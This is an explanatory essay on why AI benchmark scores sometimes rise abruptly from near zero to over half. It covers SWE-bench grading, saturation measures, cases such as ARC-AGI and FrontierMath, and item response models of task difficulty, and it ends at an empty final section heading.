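# Sudden Jumps in AI Benchmark Scores, and Whether Agent Benchmarks Can Avoid Them

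## What a benchmark score measures and what counts as a jump

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run different AI systems on the same tasks and compare the scores to rank current systems and track progress over the years. The result is usually a single percentage. On some benchmarks, the best score has stayed in single digits for a while and then passed 50% within months. People who use these scores to forecast AI, or to decide when a system needs safeguards, have to work out what such a rise means. That depends a good deal on how the percentage is produced, so it helps to follow one task from beginning to end.

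### One software repair, from complaint to verdict

The task comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 programming problems. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected the problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each one began as an "issue", a user's report of a bug or a missing feature in one of 12 popular Python packages. A programmer had already written a fix for each issue, and the package's maintainers had accepted it. The researchers went through about 90,000 proposed changes and kept those that resolved an issue, came with tests and ran without installation errors. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. On average, an issue is 195 words long, a package has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes about 33 lines.

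In this case the package was Requests, which Python programs use to fetch data from the web. A user complained that when a program supplied the word GET in binary form, Requests turned it into text with the marker for binary data still attached. Servers did not recognise the garbled word and returned "404 Not Found".

A language model by itself produces only text. To repair anything, it needs software that carries its commands to a computer, brings back the results, supplies instructions and keeps track of what has happened. This software is called a harness, or often a "scaffold". An agent is a model that runs in a loop inside a harness, taking an action and reading the result before taking the next. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built a harness for software repair and printed the full record of an attempt at the Requests bug by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Their harness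 offers a few simple commands for searching and editing, shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, rejects edits with syntax errors, and shortens older results to a single line so that the model's input does not fill up.

The agent used ten commands. It looked for the file the user had named, found two copies and opened the right one. It searched the file, found the faulty conversion at line 428 and inserted a check that decodes binary input first. Then it wrote a short script to test the case the user had reported, ran it, got a success code from the server, deleted the script and submitted the patch.

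A grader, which can be a person, another language model or a program, then judges the result. In SWE-bench, the grader is a program that applies the patch to the original code and runs the package's tests. At least one test checks the repair itself, because it fails on the old code and passes with the human fix. Others, a median of 51 per task, check that what worked before still works. A task counts as solved only if the patch applies cleanly and every test passes, as happened with the Requests bug. The agent had overlooked an existing helper function in the package that the human programmer used, but this didn't affect the result because the tests don't check for that kind of tidiness.

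SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this work, failed another task in the collection, which concerned Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The model edited the correct function but made it behave as though a certain setting were always on, so a test that ran with the setting off failed. The task was scored pass/fail, which means it counted 1 if the answer met every requirement and 0 otherwise, so an empty patch would have received the same score. Designers can choose other scoring methods. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also describes weighted scoring, in which the combined marks of several graders have to reach a threshold.

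A pass can also be misleading. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that two earlier studies of SWE-bench found a large share of passes relied on leaked solutions or on tests too weak to tell a right patch from a wrong one. When they filtered out those cases, success rates fell by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that developers checked by hand, was a response to such doubts.

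### From verdicts to a percentage

The arithmetic is simple. If a benchmark has *n* tasks and the verdict on task *i* is *x*ᵢ, either 0 or 1, the score is

score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*.

With the harness of Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, which makes 12.47 percent.

Two things complicate the interpretation of this score. The first is chance, because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent has some probability *p*ᵢ of solving task *i* on a given attempt, and its expected score is the average of those probabilities. A score of 50 percent can therefore mean that the agent always solves half of the tasks and never the others, or that it solves each task about half the time. Yang and colleagues repeated their test six times on a subset of 300 tasks. The total score changed little, but the results on individual tasks changed considerably.

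A score also depends on the harness. GPT-4 Turbo was first tested on the same benchmark without one. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its patch in one go, without running anything. It scored 1.31 percent this way, compared with 12.47 percent for the same model with a harness. The harness's design matters too. On the 300-task subset, the model solved 11 percent with an ordinary command line and 18 percent with the specialised commands. Comparisons across models are therefore often less clean than they look, because the harnesses may differ as well. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the models on its list with the same harness.

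Charts of AI progress usually show the frontier score, the best score anyone has published on a benchmark by a given date. As long as the tasks and grading stay fixed, the frontier score cannot fall. The top-scoring systems at two dates may differ in model, harness, or both.

### Floor, ceiling and saturation

Scores hardly differ in the ranges near 0 percent (the floor) and near 100 percent (the ceiling), even between very different systems.

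The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of issues. Jimenez and colleagues also recorded how often each model wrote a patch that could be applied to the code at all. The rate was about 43 percent for Claude 2, 54 percent for the larger SWE-Llama and 26 percent for ChatGPT-3.5, yet the shares of issues the three models resolved were within two percentage points of each other. Writing a patch that can be applied is much easier than resolving an issue, and SWE-Llama did it most often without resolving the most issues. Still, a repair requires such a patch, and the headline scores were too close to zero to reflect more than a little of the difference in how often the models produced one.

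A very low score is also ambiguous, because the tasks may be too hard for current systems or there may be something wrong with them. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken. For example, its tests might require a file name that isn't in the instructions.

At the ceiling the trouble is that only the hardest tasks are left, so a large improvement in ability adds a point or two. The practical ceiling may lie below 100 percent as well, since no honest repair can pass a faulty test. Once the best systems are all up there, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers say that it is saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into something that one can calculate. They take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and ask whether the gap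 between them is large compared with the noise to be expected from a limited number of tasks:

noise = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ]

saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / noise.

Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* where the usual standard error formula has *n*, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. An index near 1 means that the top five systems are practically indistinguishable. On a 400-task benchmark where the best system scores 90 percent and the fifth best scores 85 percent, the noise is about 10 percentage points, *R* is 0.48, and the index is 0.79, which counts as high.

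If the same benchmark had a best score of 3 percent and a fifth best of 1 percent, the index would be 0.81, practically the same. The formula therefore gives similar values to a test that every system passes and one that every system fails. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish the two cases by calling crowding near the maximum score "saturation" and crowding lower down "stagnation". They add that a stagnant benchmark can become informative again after a change in how models work, such as the arrival of models that reason at length or use tools. They calculated the index for 60 benchmarks, and 29 had a high or very high value, meaning 0.7 or more. Because the index measures only crowding, those 29 may include some benchmarks that systems have not come close to solving.

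### What counts as a jump

Here, a jump means a rise in the frontier score from below 10 percent to above 50 percent within about a year or a few model releases. The exact thresholds are conventions, and 8 and 60 percent would work about as well. They mark the change from the best system failing nearly every task to succeeding on more than half of them.

New benchmarks tend to start with low scores because designers aim for them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that the best systems score between 0.1 and 10 percent when a benchmark first appears. The advice comes from Ofir Press, one of the makers of SWE-bench, who regards a benchmark as already dead if the top model gets 80 percent on the first day. The speed at which scores then rise still needs an explanation.

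"Fast" can mean several things here, and the obvious way to measure it is by the month. Calendar time matters to a company or government that has to prepare for a new capability, but how fast scores appear to rise also depends on when somebody ran the test. Kapoor and colleagues note that a single agent benchmark could take weeks to run and that leaderboards often lack the latest models. If nobody runs a test for ten months, steady progress during that time will look like a sudden jump.

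Jumps can also be measured by model release instead of by calendar time. Suppose a frontier score climbs from 8 to 56 percent in a year, over six releases that add eight points each. This is a jump by the calendar, but anyone who followed the releases saw the score rise gradually. If a single release adds all 48 points, there are no intermediate scores to observe. Releases are an uneven unit, however, because firms decide how often to release models, and a minor update counts as much as a new generation.

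The third comparison is with a steadier measure of ability over the same period. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the steadier measure rose at its usual pace while the benchmark went from 8 to 56 percent, the jump probably comes from how this benchmark converts ability into a percentage. If both rose sharply together, the systems themselves more likely changed abruptly. Of the three senses of "sudden", this one is the most informative about causes. It is also the hardest to establish, because the steadier measure depends on someone's choice of tasks and harnesses too, and that choice may partly explain its smooth curve.

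Jumps matter mainly because they make early warning harder. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced, tied safeguards to what a model can do. In a passage quoted by El Filali and Bedar, it described evaluations as tests meant to give "early warning when a model is approaching a capability threshold". A score near zero provides little such warning. It does put a limit on what the tested agent can do today, at least with the harness it was given, but a score of 3 percent may be followed by 5 percent or by 55, and a forecaster can't tell which from the score alone. A forecaster who extends a flat line will expect the capability too late, and a safeguard required at some middling score may fall due all at once, with no time left to build it.

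How worrying a jump is depends on its cause. When GPT-4 Turbo went from 1.31 to 12.47 percent, the model had not changed, but the agent repaired more bugs, so the gain was real. Correcting a grader can raise a score without any more bugs being repaired. Other jumps may mix the two, or may be ordinary progress that the scoring makes appear to happen within a few months. For any given jump, it matters which part comes from the measurement and whether a better-designed benchmark could remove that part.

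## Which benchmarks jumped, and how fast

Since 2021, the best scores on several well-known benchmarks have risen from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. The table gives the last best score under 10 percent, the first one over 50 percent, and the time between them. "At most" means that systems may have crossed one of the two thresholds between the dates shown.

| Benchmark | Last best score below 10% | First best score above 50% | Months between | Same tasks and harness? |
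|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) | 50.3% (June 2022) | about 16 | Same tasks, different procedure |
| SWE-bench | 3.8% (about March 2024) | 53% (about November 2024) | 7 to 8 | No, neither |
| ARC-AGI-1, general language models only | 5% (May 2024) | 75.7% (December 2024) | 7 | Same kind of tasks, far more computing per task |
| OSWorld | None (12.2% at launch, April 2024) | 60.8% (August 2025) | at most 16 | No, neither |
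| ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% (May 2025) | 54% (December 2025) | 7 | Same tasks; one of two systems had a special harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | at most 14 | No, corrected tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | at most 6 | Yes |

### The individual cases

MATH is the oldest of these. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, and the best model it tested solved 6.9 percent. Nearly sixteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported 50.3 percent for Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. The researchers had Minerva answer each problem many times and took the most frequent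 answer, so the procedure had changed as well as the model. Forecasts that Steinhardt had commissioned the year before put the expected score for June 2022 at 12.7 percent (*AI Forecasting*, 2022).

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of three benchmarks. In the first two, a system gets a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The first version dates from 2019, and general language models scored below 10 percent on it for years. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (Chollet, 2024) reports 5 percent for GPT-4o and 75.7 percent for a preview of OpenAI's o3. One model, o1-preview, scored between them, at about 18 percent in September 2024.

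Whether ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped depends on which systems one counts. Programs written specially for these puzzles had already reached about 20 percent in a public contest in 2020. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best contest entries rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during 2024, on a separate hidden set of puzzles. If those programs are included, the best score left the single digits in 2020 and took four more years to pass 50 percent. The seven months in the table apply only to general-purpose models.

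More intermediate scores are available for ARC-AGI-2. On the foundation's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6 percent in May 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 16 percent in July, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45 percent in November. In December, two systems reached 54 percent within about a week of each other: a harness that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro without an added harness. Poetiq's harness therefore brought that score forward by only a few days. The overall rise was fast, but most of it came in steps over successive releases, with the largest in November.

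ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a best score of 0.5 percent at launch in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. The foundation uses one standard harness for comparisons, so these scores are the most comparable in the table. They also rose the fastest. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

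The SWE-bench row is much harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues gave 3.8 percent as the best result before their agent, from a model that wrote its patch in one go. OpenHands, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the 53 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that leaves out tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions, so scores on it are generally higher. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that GPT-4o, with the same harness, solved 16 percent of the original benchmark and 33.2 percent of the new one. Changing the tasks alone therefore raised GPT-4o's score by 17 points, about a third of the whole rise in the table, though the effect may differ for other systems.

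The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent, by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Between those dates, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version, which has 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. A correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, so some of the rise probably comes from the corrections. But GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 31 percent on the uncorrected problems in January 2026.

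OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop software. The best agent in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) completed 12.2 percent of the tasks, while people completed 72 percent. Sixteen months later, *CoAct-1* (Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 60.8 percent, shortly after the benchmark's maintainers had repaired many of its tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports an overall rise from about 12 to 66 percent. This improvement was large and quick, but it doesn't meet the definition of a jump because the starting score was above the 10 percent threshold. With a threshold of 15 percent, OSWorld would be in the same class as MATH.

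In most rows, the gains reflect both better models and some change in the test. Changes in the test do not explain all of the gains, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fastest with its tasks and harness held fixed, and GPT-5.2 Pro crossed 50 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without a special harness.

### Slower rises and benchmarks that are still low

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, could never have jumped in this sense. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent, and GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the benchmark came out in late 2023. In a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, says GPQA took about two years to saturate. Scores spiked sharply around the release of OpenAI's o1, the first of the models trained to reason at length before they answer, but they still had room to rise, whereas some supposedly hard mathematics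 benchmarks were saturated as soon as o1 appeared. Burnham credits the work that went into GPQA, in which specialists tried out one another's questions to make sure they were difficult even for scientists from neighbouring fields. That may well have helped, although one long-lived benchmark is weak evidence of it.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. No model reached 10 percent when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name. Ten months later, Google reported 37.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, which is a steady climb. But xAI had already claimed 50.7 percent in July 2025, by running several copies of Grok 4 in parallel with tools and counting only the questions without images. The benchmark is therefore a slow case or a six-month jump, depending on what help the model may have. Scores have continued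 to rise, and the best on a version called Diamond was 60.6 percent in October 2026, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI.

The Remote Labor Index was until recently the standard example of an agent benchmark with near-zero scores. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 real freelance projects, including architectural plans, 3D models, videos and data analysis, and found that the best agent could do 2.5 percent of them to a professional standard. The projects took the original freelancers an average of 29 hours each. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

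A score of 2.5 percent means only six projects. The record then rose to ten projects with Claude Opus 4.6, to 38 (15.8 percent) with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and to 51 (21.3 percent) by October. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report by Welingelichte Kringen, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3 percent, or 99 projects, on the owners' ranking of 10 November. Its figures for the next three models match those Scale Labs published in October, so there is no particular reason to doubt the new one.

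This could soon become a jump. The last published record under 10 percent was 4.2 percent, and the first over 10 came in July 2026. If an agent passes 50 percent by the middle of 2027, the record will have gone from below 10 percent to above 50 in about a year. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale, estimates that the record doubles every three months, which fits the roughly four doublings of the past year. But as Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage cannot go above 100, so a score of 41 percent can double only once more.

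The test conditions have also become much more generous. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the July results, reports that each agent now gets up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where the work needs one, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its work until that critic approves it or the money runs out. The budget per project has risen from $30 at launch to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The centre says that the critic improves results, but it gives no figures for the older models under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent comes from better models.

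The benchmark's owners have at least kept using human graders. They also built a cheaper automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about four older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while the human evaluators gave it 6.3 percent. Switching to the automated judge would have created a false jump in the benchmark's scores.

Scores on Surge AI's agent benchmark *DAYJOB* are still low. It includes 50 assignments from professional tax work, in which an agent must search client records for problems the client may have missed. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95 percent of the marks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on ARC-AGI-3, passes 4.8 percent. The pass mark is very strict, and Surge sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding work that models cannot do. But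 Hong (2026) found a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own offices. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a software benchmark on the Scale Labs leaderboards. Models of the same generation can score near the minimum on one benchmark and near the maximum on another.

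### How common saturation is

These cases are all well known, and they give little idea of what happens to benchmarks in general. Two larger studies help, although neither counted jumps as defined here.

Akhtar and colleagues found 29 of their 60 benchmarks saturated and put 14 of those in the very high group, with an index of at least 0.9. They also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, to see which were associated with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. This difference is modest and not statistically significant on its own, but age was still one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all the properties together.

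The other was the number of tasks, with larger benchmarks being less saturated. Part of this relationship is built into the index, because its formula includes the number of tasks. In the earlier example, with 400 tasks and scores of 90 and 85 percent, the index was 0.79. With 10,000 tasks and the same scores, it is 0.32. This is a reasonable property for the index to have, since a larger test measures small differences more precisely.

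Several popular safeguards made no visible difference. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, though this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks that require written answers did no better than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains most of their advantage. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. But on the first version of ARC-AGI, which the study gives as an example of an expert-written benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation measured a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

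The "nearly half" figure is also less certain than it appears. When the researchers used the ordinary formula for the standard error, with *n* in place of √*n*, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. Using *n* makes the estimated noise smaller, which lowers every index, so the count of saturated benchmarks could only have stayed the same or fallen. The study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others than about how many are saturated.

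*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the older, larger study and covers the years before today's chatbots. It collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in image recognition and language processing. The 654 benchmarks with at least five record scores over at least a year gave 1,079 score curves, because some benchmarks report several kinds of score. A program classified 460 of the curves as rising continuously, 378 as rising early and then flattening out, and 241 as staying flat for a long time before a sudden rise.

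So about 22 percent of the curves look like a jump. But the researchers rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before sorting it, so they could compare benchmarks with different kinds of scores. A benchmark that stayed at 80 percent for two years and then rose to 84 therefore has the same shape as one that stayed at 5 and then rose to 60. The researchers also estimated, from a sample of papers, that their source, the website Papers With Code, held only about a third of all record-setting results. If the intermediate results are missing, a gradual rise looks sudden. Both problems suggest that fewer than 22 percent were jumps as this table defines them, but sudden rises clearly did not begin with large language models.

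### Which benchmarks never enter the record

Nearly all the benchmarks in the table had low scores when they came out, as their designers intended. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers gave each proposed question to several leading models and kept it only if the models got it wrong.

Filtering out the questions a model has already solved can slightly raise its score on a later attempt. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate questions. It tries each question once, and the designers remove the 200 it solves. Its score on the remaining 800 is zero, but on a second try it will solve about 160 of them, or 20 percent, without having improved. This effect matters when scores are near zero, but it is too small to take a model past 50 percent unless the designers started with questions that the model could usually answer.

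A low starting score is also much easier to notice in hindsight. If scores then rise quickly, the benchmark appears in company announcements and on charts of AI progress. If they don't, other researchers may have little reason to report another score of 2 percent, and the benchmark can be forgotten. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues studied had results from three or more dates, which they take as a sign that many benchmarks fail to attract users. Their data don't show how many of the abandoned ones had scores near zero, and some probably failed for other reasons, such as the lack of a public leaderboard.

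Akhtar and colleagues filtered benchmarks in the same way in the newer study. They left out benchmarks without a reasonably current leaderboard, and they took benchmarks from AI developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports. These rules are sensible for studying whether the tests in common use still work, but they also exclude most of the tests on which scores barely changed.

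Some rapid rises are also missing from the record. Burnham says in the Epoch AI podcast that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero", and that this has changed. His colleague Tom Adamczewski gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before it was published. A chart of published scores would show those tasks starting near the ceiling, but not how quickly models had got there.

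To find out how often a low score leads to a jump, someone would have to list every benchmark that started below 10 percent in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and keep testing new models on them. Neither study did this. Until someone does, a forecaster with a new benchmark at 3 percent can see from the table that scores may reach 50 percent in only six months, but has no good estimate of how likely that is.

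## How tasks of similar difficulty turn steady progress into a jump

If a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, its best score can rise sharply within months even when AI systems improve at a constant rate, because a system good enough for one task is good enough for nearly all of them. Psychologists who design exams have a formula that describes this effect, and it can also be used to calculate how widely the tasks would have to differ in difficulty for the score to rise gradually.

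### The item response model

An item response model works out the chance that a system solves a task from the system's ability and the task's difficulty, which share one scale. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance is 88 percent if its ability is two units above the difficulty, and 12 percent if it is two units below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on any task. The system's expected benchmark score is its average chance of success across all the tasks.

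If every task is equally hard, the score is the same as the chance of solving any one task. The score is 10 percent when the system's ability is 2.2 units below the tasks' difficulty and 50 percent when the two are equal, so rising from 10 to 50 percent takes 2.2 units of ability.

Now suppose the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6, so about two thirds of the tasks lie within six units of the average. A good approximation for the average chance of success treats the gradual rise of the success curve as an extra spread of about 1.7 units, which combines with the spread of the tasks to give √(6² + 1.7²), or about 6.2. Ten percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, so raising the average chance of success from 10 to 50 percent takes 1.28 × 6.2, or about 8 units.

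The table shows both benchmarks while ability rises by two units every six months.

| Month | Ability minus average difficulty | Score if all tasks are equally hard | Score if difficulties have a standard deviation of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 6 | −6 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 12 | −4 | 2% | 26% |
| 18 | −2 | 12% | 37% |
| 24 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | +2 | 88% | 63% |
| 36 | +4 | 98% | 74% |

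Both columns show the same systems. On the first benchmark, they seem to make no progress for a year, and then the score rises from 10 to 50 percent in less than seven months. On the second, the same increase takes two years.

Making all the tasks harder by the same amount delays the rise in scores but leaves it just as steep. A small spread in difficulty makes the rise only slightly more gradual. With a standard deviation of 1, the score climbs from 10 to 50 percent over 2.5 units instead of 2.2, and doubling the 2.2 units requires a standard deviation of about 3.

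The scores on ARC-AGI-2 fit this picture rather well. Between the four record scores from May to December 2025, the gains were about 4, 7 and then 9 points a month. If the tasks were equally hard, the formula converts this apparent acceleration into a gain of about 0.36 units a month in all three periods.

However, four scores are very little evidence, and they can't show that the tasks were equally hard. With a standard deviation of 6, the same scores correspond to about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 units a month, which is nearly as steady, so slow progress on similar tasks looks almost the same on a chart as fast progress on varied ones.

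Repeated attempts at each task can show whether the tasks are equally hard or vary widely in difficulty. If a system scores 50 percent on equally hard tasks, it should solve each of them about half the time. If task difficulty had a standard deviation of 6, the system would have a 10 to 90 percent chance of success on only 29 percent of the tasks, and it would nearly always solve or nearly always fail the rest. When Yang and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench runs, many individual results changed, so many of the tasks were probably close to the agent's level.

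### Where a narrow spread comes from

Exams for people often have a narrow spread of difficulty by design. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) explains that test designers frequently choose questions of average difficulty because these make the results more consistent. Such a "peaked" test precisely measures people whose ability is close to that difficulty, but measures everyone else much less precisely.

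The tasks in an AI benchmark can end up similar in difficulty because its designers ask for questions at one level of expertise. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems, and GPQA's questions were meant to be too hard for scientists from neighbouring fields. Anyone who submitted easy questions to either benchmark would have seemed to be ignoring the instructions.

Filtering narrows the range of difficulty further. Phan and colleagues filtered Humanity's Last Exam by rejecting questions that leading models could already answer. Suppose the difficulty of the proposed questions has a standard deviation of 6, and the designers drop whatever one model of average ability solves on a single try. About half the questions survive, nearly all from the harder end. Raising a score from 10 to 50 percent on these questions takes roughly 4.5 units of ability, instead of 8 on the unfiltered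 set. The discarded questions are the ones on which weaker systems would have shown some progress.

Humanity's Last Exam also has a limit at the hard end, because every question needs a known answer that a grader can easily check. This rules out problems that no expert has solved. Even so, filtering out easy questions doesn't make a jump inevitable, because the questions that remain can still differ a great deal. Those in Humanity's Last Exam cover dozens of subjects, and the best score without tools climbed steadily.

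Designers may also misjudge the spread of difficulty, because tasks that differ in difficulty for people may be about equally hard for a model. A problem that needs an obscure theorem can be too hard for most mathematicians but simple for a model whose training data included the theorem. Difficulty labels based on human judgement are therefore only a rough guide to how much difficulty varies for a model.

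### Whether percentages are an even scale

How much ability a system must gain to score one more percentage point depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. When all the tasks in the table are equally hard, one two-unit rise in ability adds 10 points and the next adds 38. A steeper line on a chart of scores is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has sped up, and a score of 50 percent doesn't mean that a system is halfway to anything in particular.

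FrontierMath's three lower tiers, for example, originally had about 300 problems, so a model that solves 60 more of them than the last one scores about 20 percentage points higher. The new model may be much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same either way, so someone has to look at the problems to tell which happened.

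The second possibility is also a problem for the simple item response model, which treats ability as a single quantity. If one system solves 40 percent of the easier problems and 20 percent of the hardest, while another solves 60 percent and 5 percent, neither is better on both. If many tasks depend on one missing skill, they behave almost like a single large task, and the score can jump even when the problems look varied.

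Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the stronger claim that no measure of AI capability has even units. The item response model's units appear even because of the S-shaped curve the researcher assumes. Other curves can fit the same results about as well and would space the systems differently. Without the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every task, the results support little more than a ranking.

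Lewis also argues that a perfect scale for answering questions would still not measure the ability people care about. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not necessarily 50 percent better at maths than someone who gets four. He makes similar objections to combined indices and to scales based on human working time.

He is right that none of these numbers can measure how much more capable one model is than another in general. It also follows that progress can be "steady" only on a chosen scale, so if researchers define ability as the percentage itself, ability did jump.

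But this criticism doesn't affect the comparison between benchmarks. In the table, scores rise from 12 to 50 percent on one benchmark and from 37 to 50 percent on the other between the systems at months 18 and 24. Stretching or squeezing the ability scale between those two systems changes none of these scores. If the same models improve suddenly on one test and gradually on another, the difference must come from the tests.

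Forecasters can also work without an even scale, as long as progress on the scale they use has been regular enough to extrapolate. They have to check this against later results, because anyone can find a scale that turns past scores into a straight line. Some percentages are also meaningful without any theory of ability. The share of freelance projects that a client would accept is worth knowing in its own right, at least for those projects, and Lewis himself regards economic measures as perhaps the least bad.

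Lewis compares the present situation to the early days of thermometers, when different liquids gave different temperature scales. Physicists eventually resolved the disagreement by improving their theories and instruments together. He doubts that the same will happen for AI, where people disagree much more about what they are trying to measure.

### Curves fitted to record scores

If ability rises steadily on the scale of the item response model, record scores should follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at the bottom and top and quickly in the middle. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted three curves to the record scores of five benchmarks between 2019 and 2025: a straight line, a logistic curve (a symmetrical S) and a Gompertz curve (an S that levels off more slowly than it takes off). It compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close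 fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better.

| Benchmark | Record scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

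By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than two means very little, so only two results are clear. The straight line does best on MATH, even though MATH is one of the benchmarks that jumped, and both S-shaped curves do better than the line on GPQA Diamond.

Even those results are shaky. The S-shaped curves have four parameters each, and no benchmark has more than ten points to fit. GPQA Diamond has only eight, so the standard small-sample correction to the AIC would put the straight line ahead there as well. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval levels off at 104 percent, which is impossible. Krakauer says that the small sample makes rigorous conclusions provisional, and these fits are too weak to confirm or rule out the item response explanation. Even if they were stronger, we could learn little from them about the spread of difficulty, because a wide spread also produces an S-shaped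 curve, just a flatter one.

### The price of a wide spread

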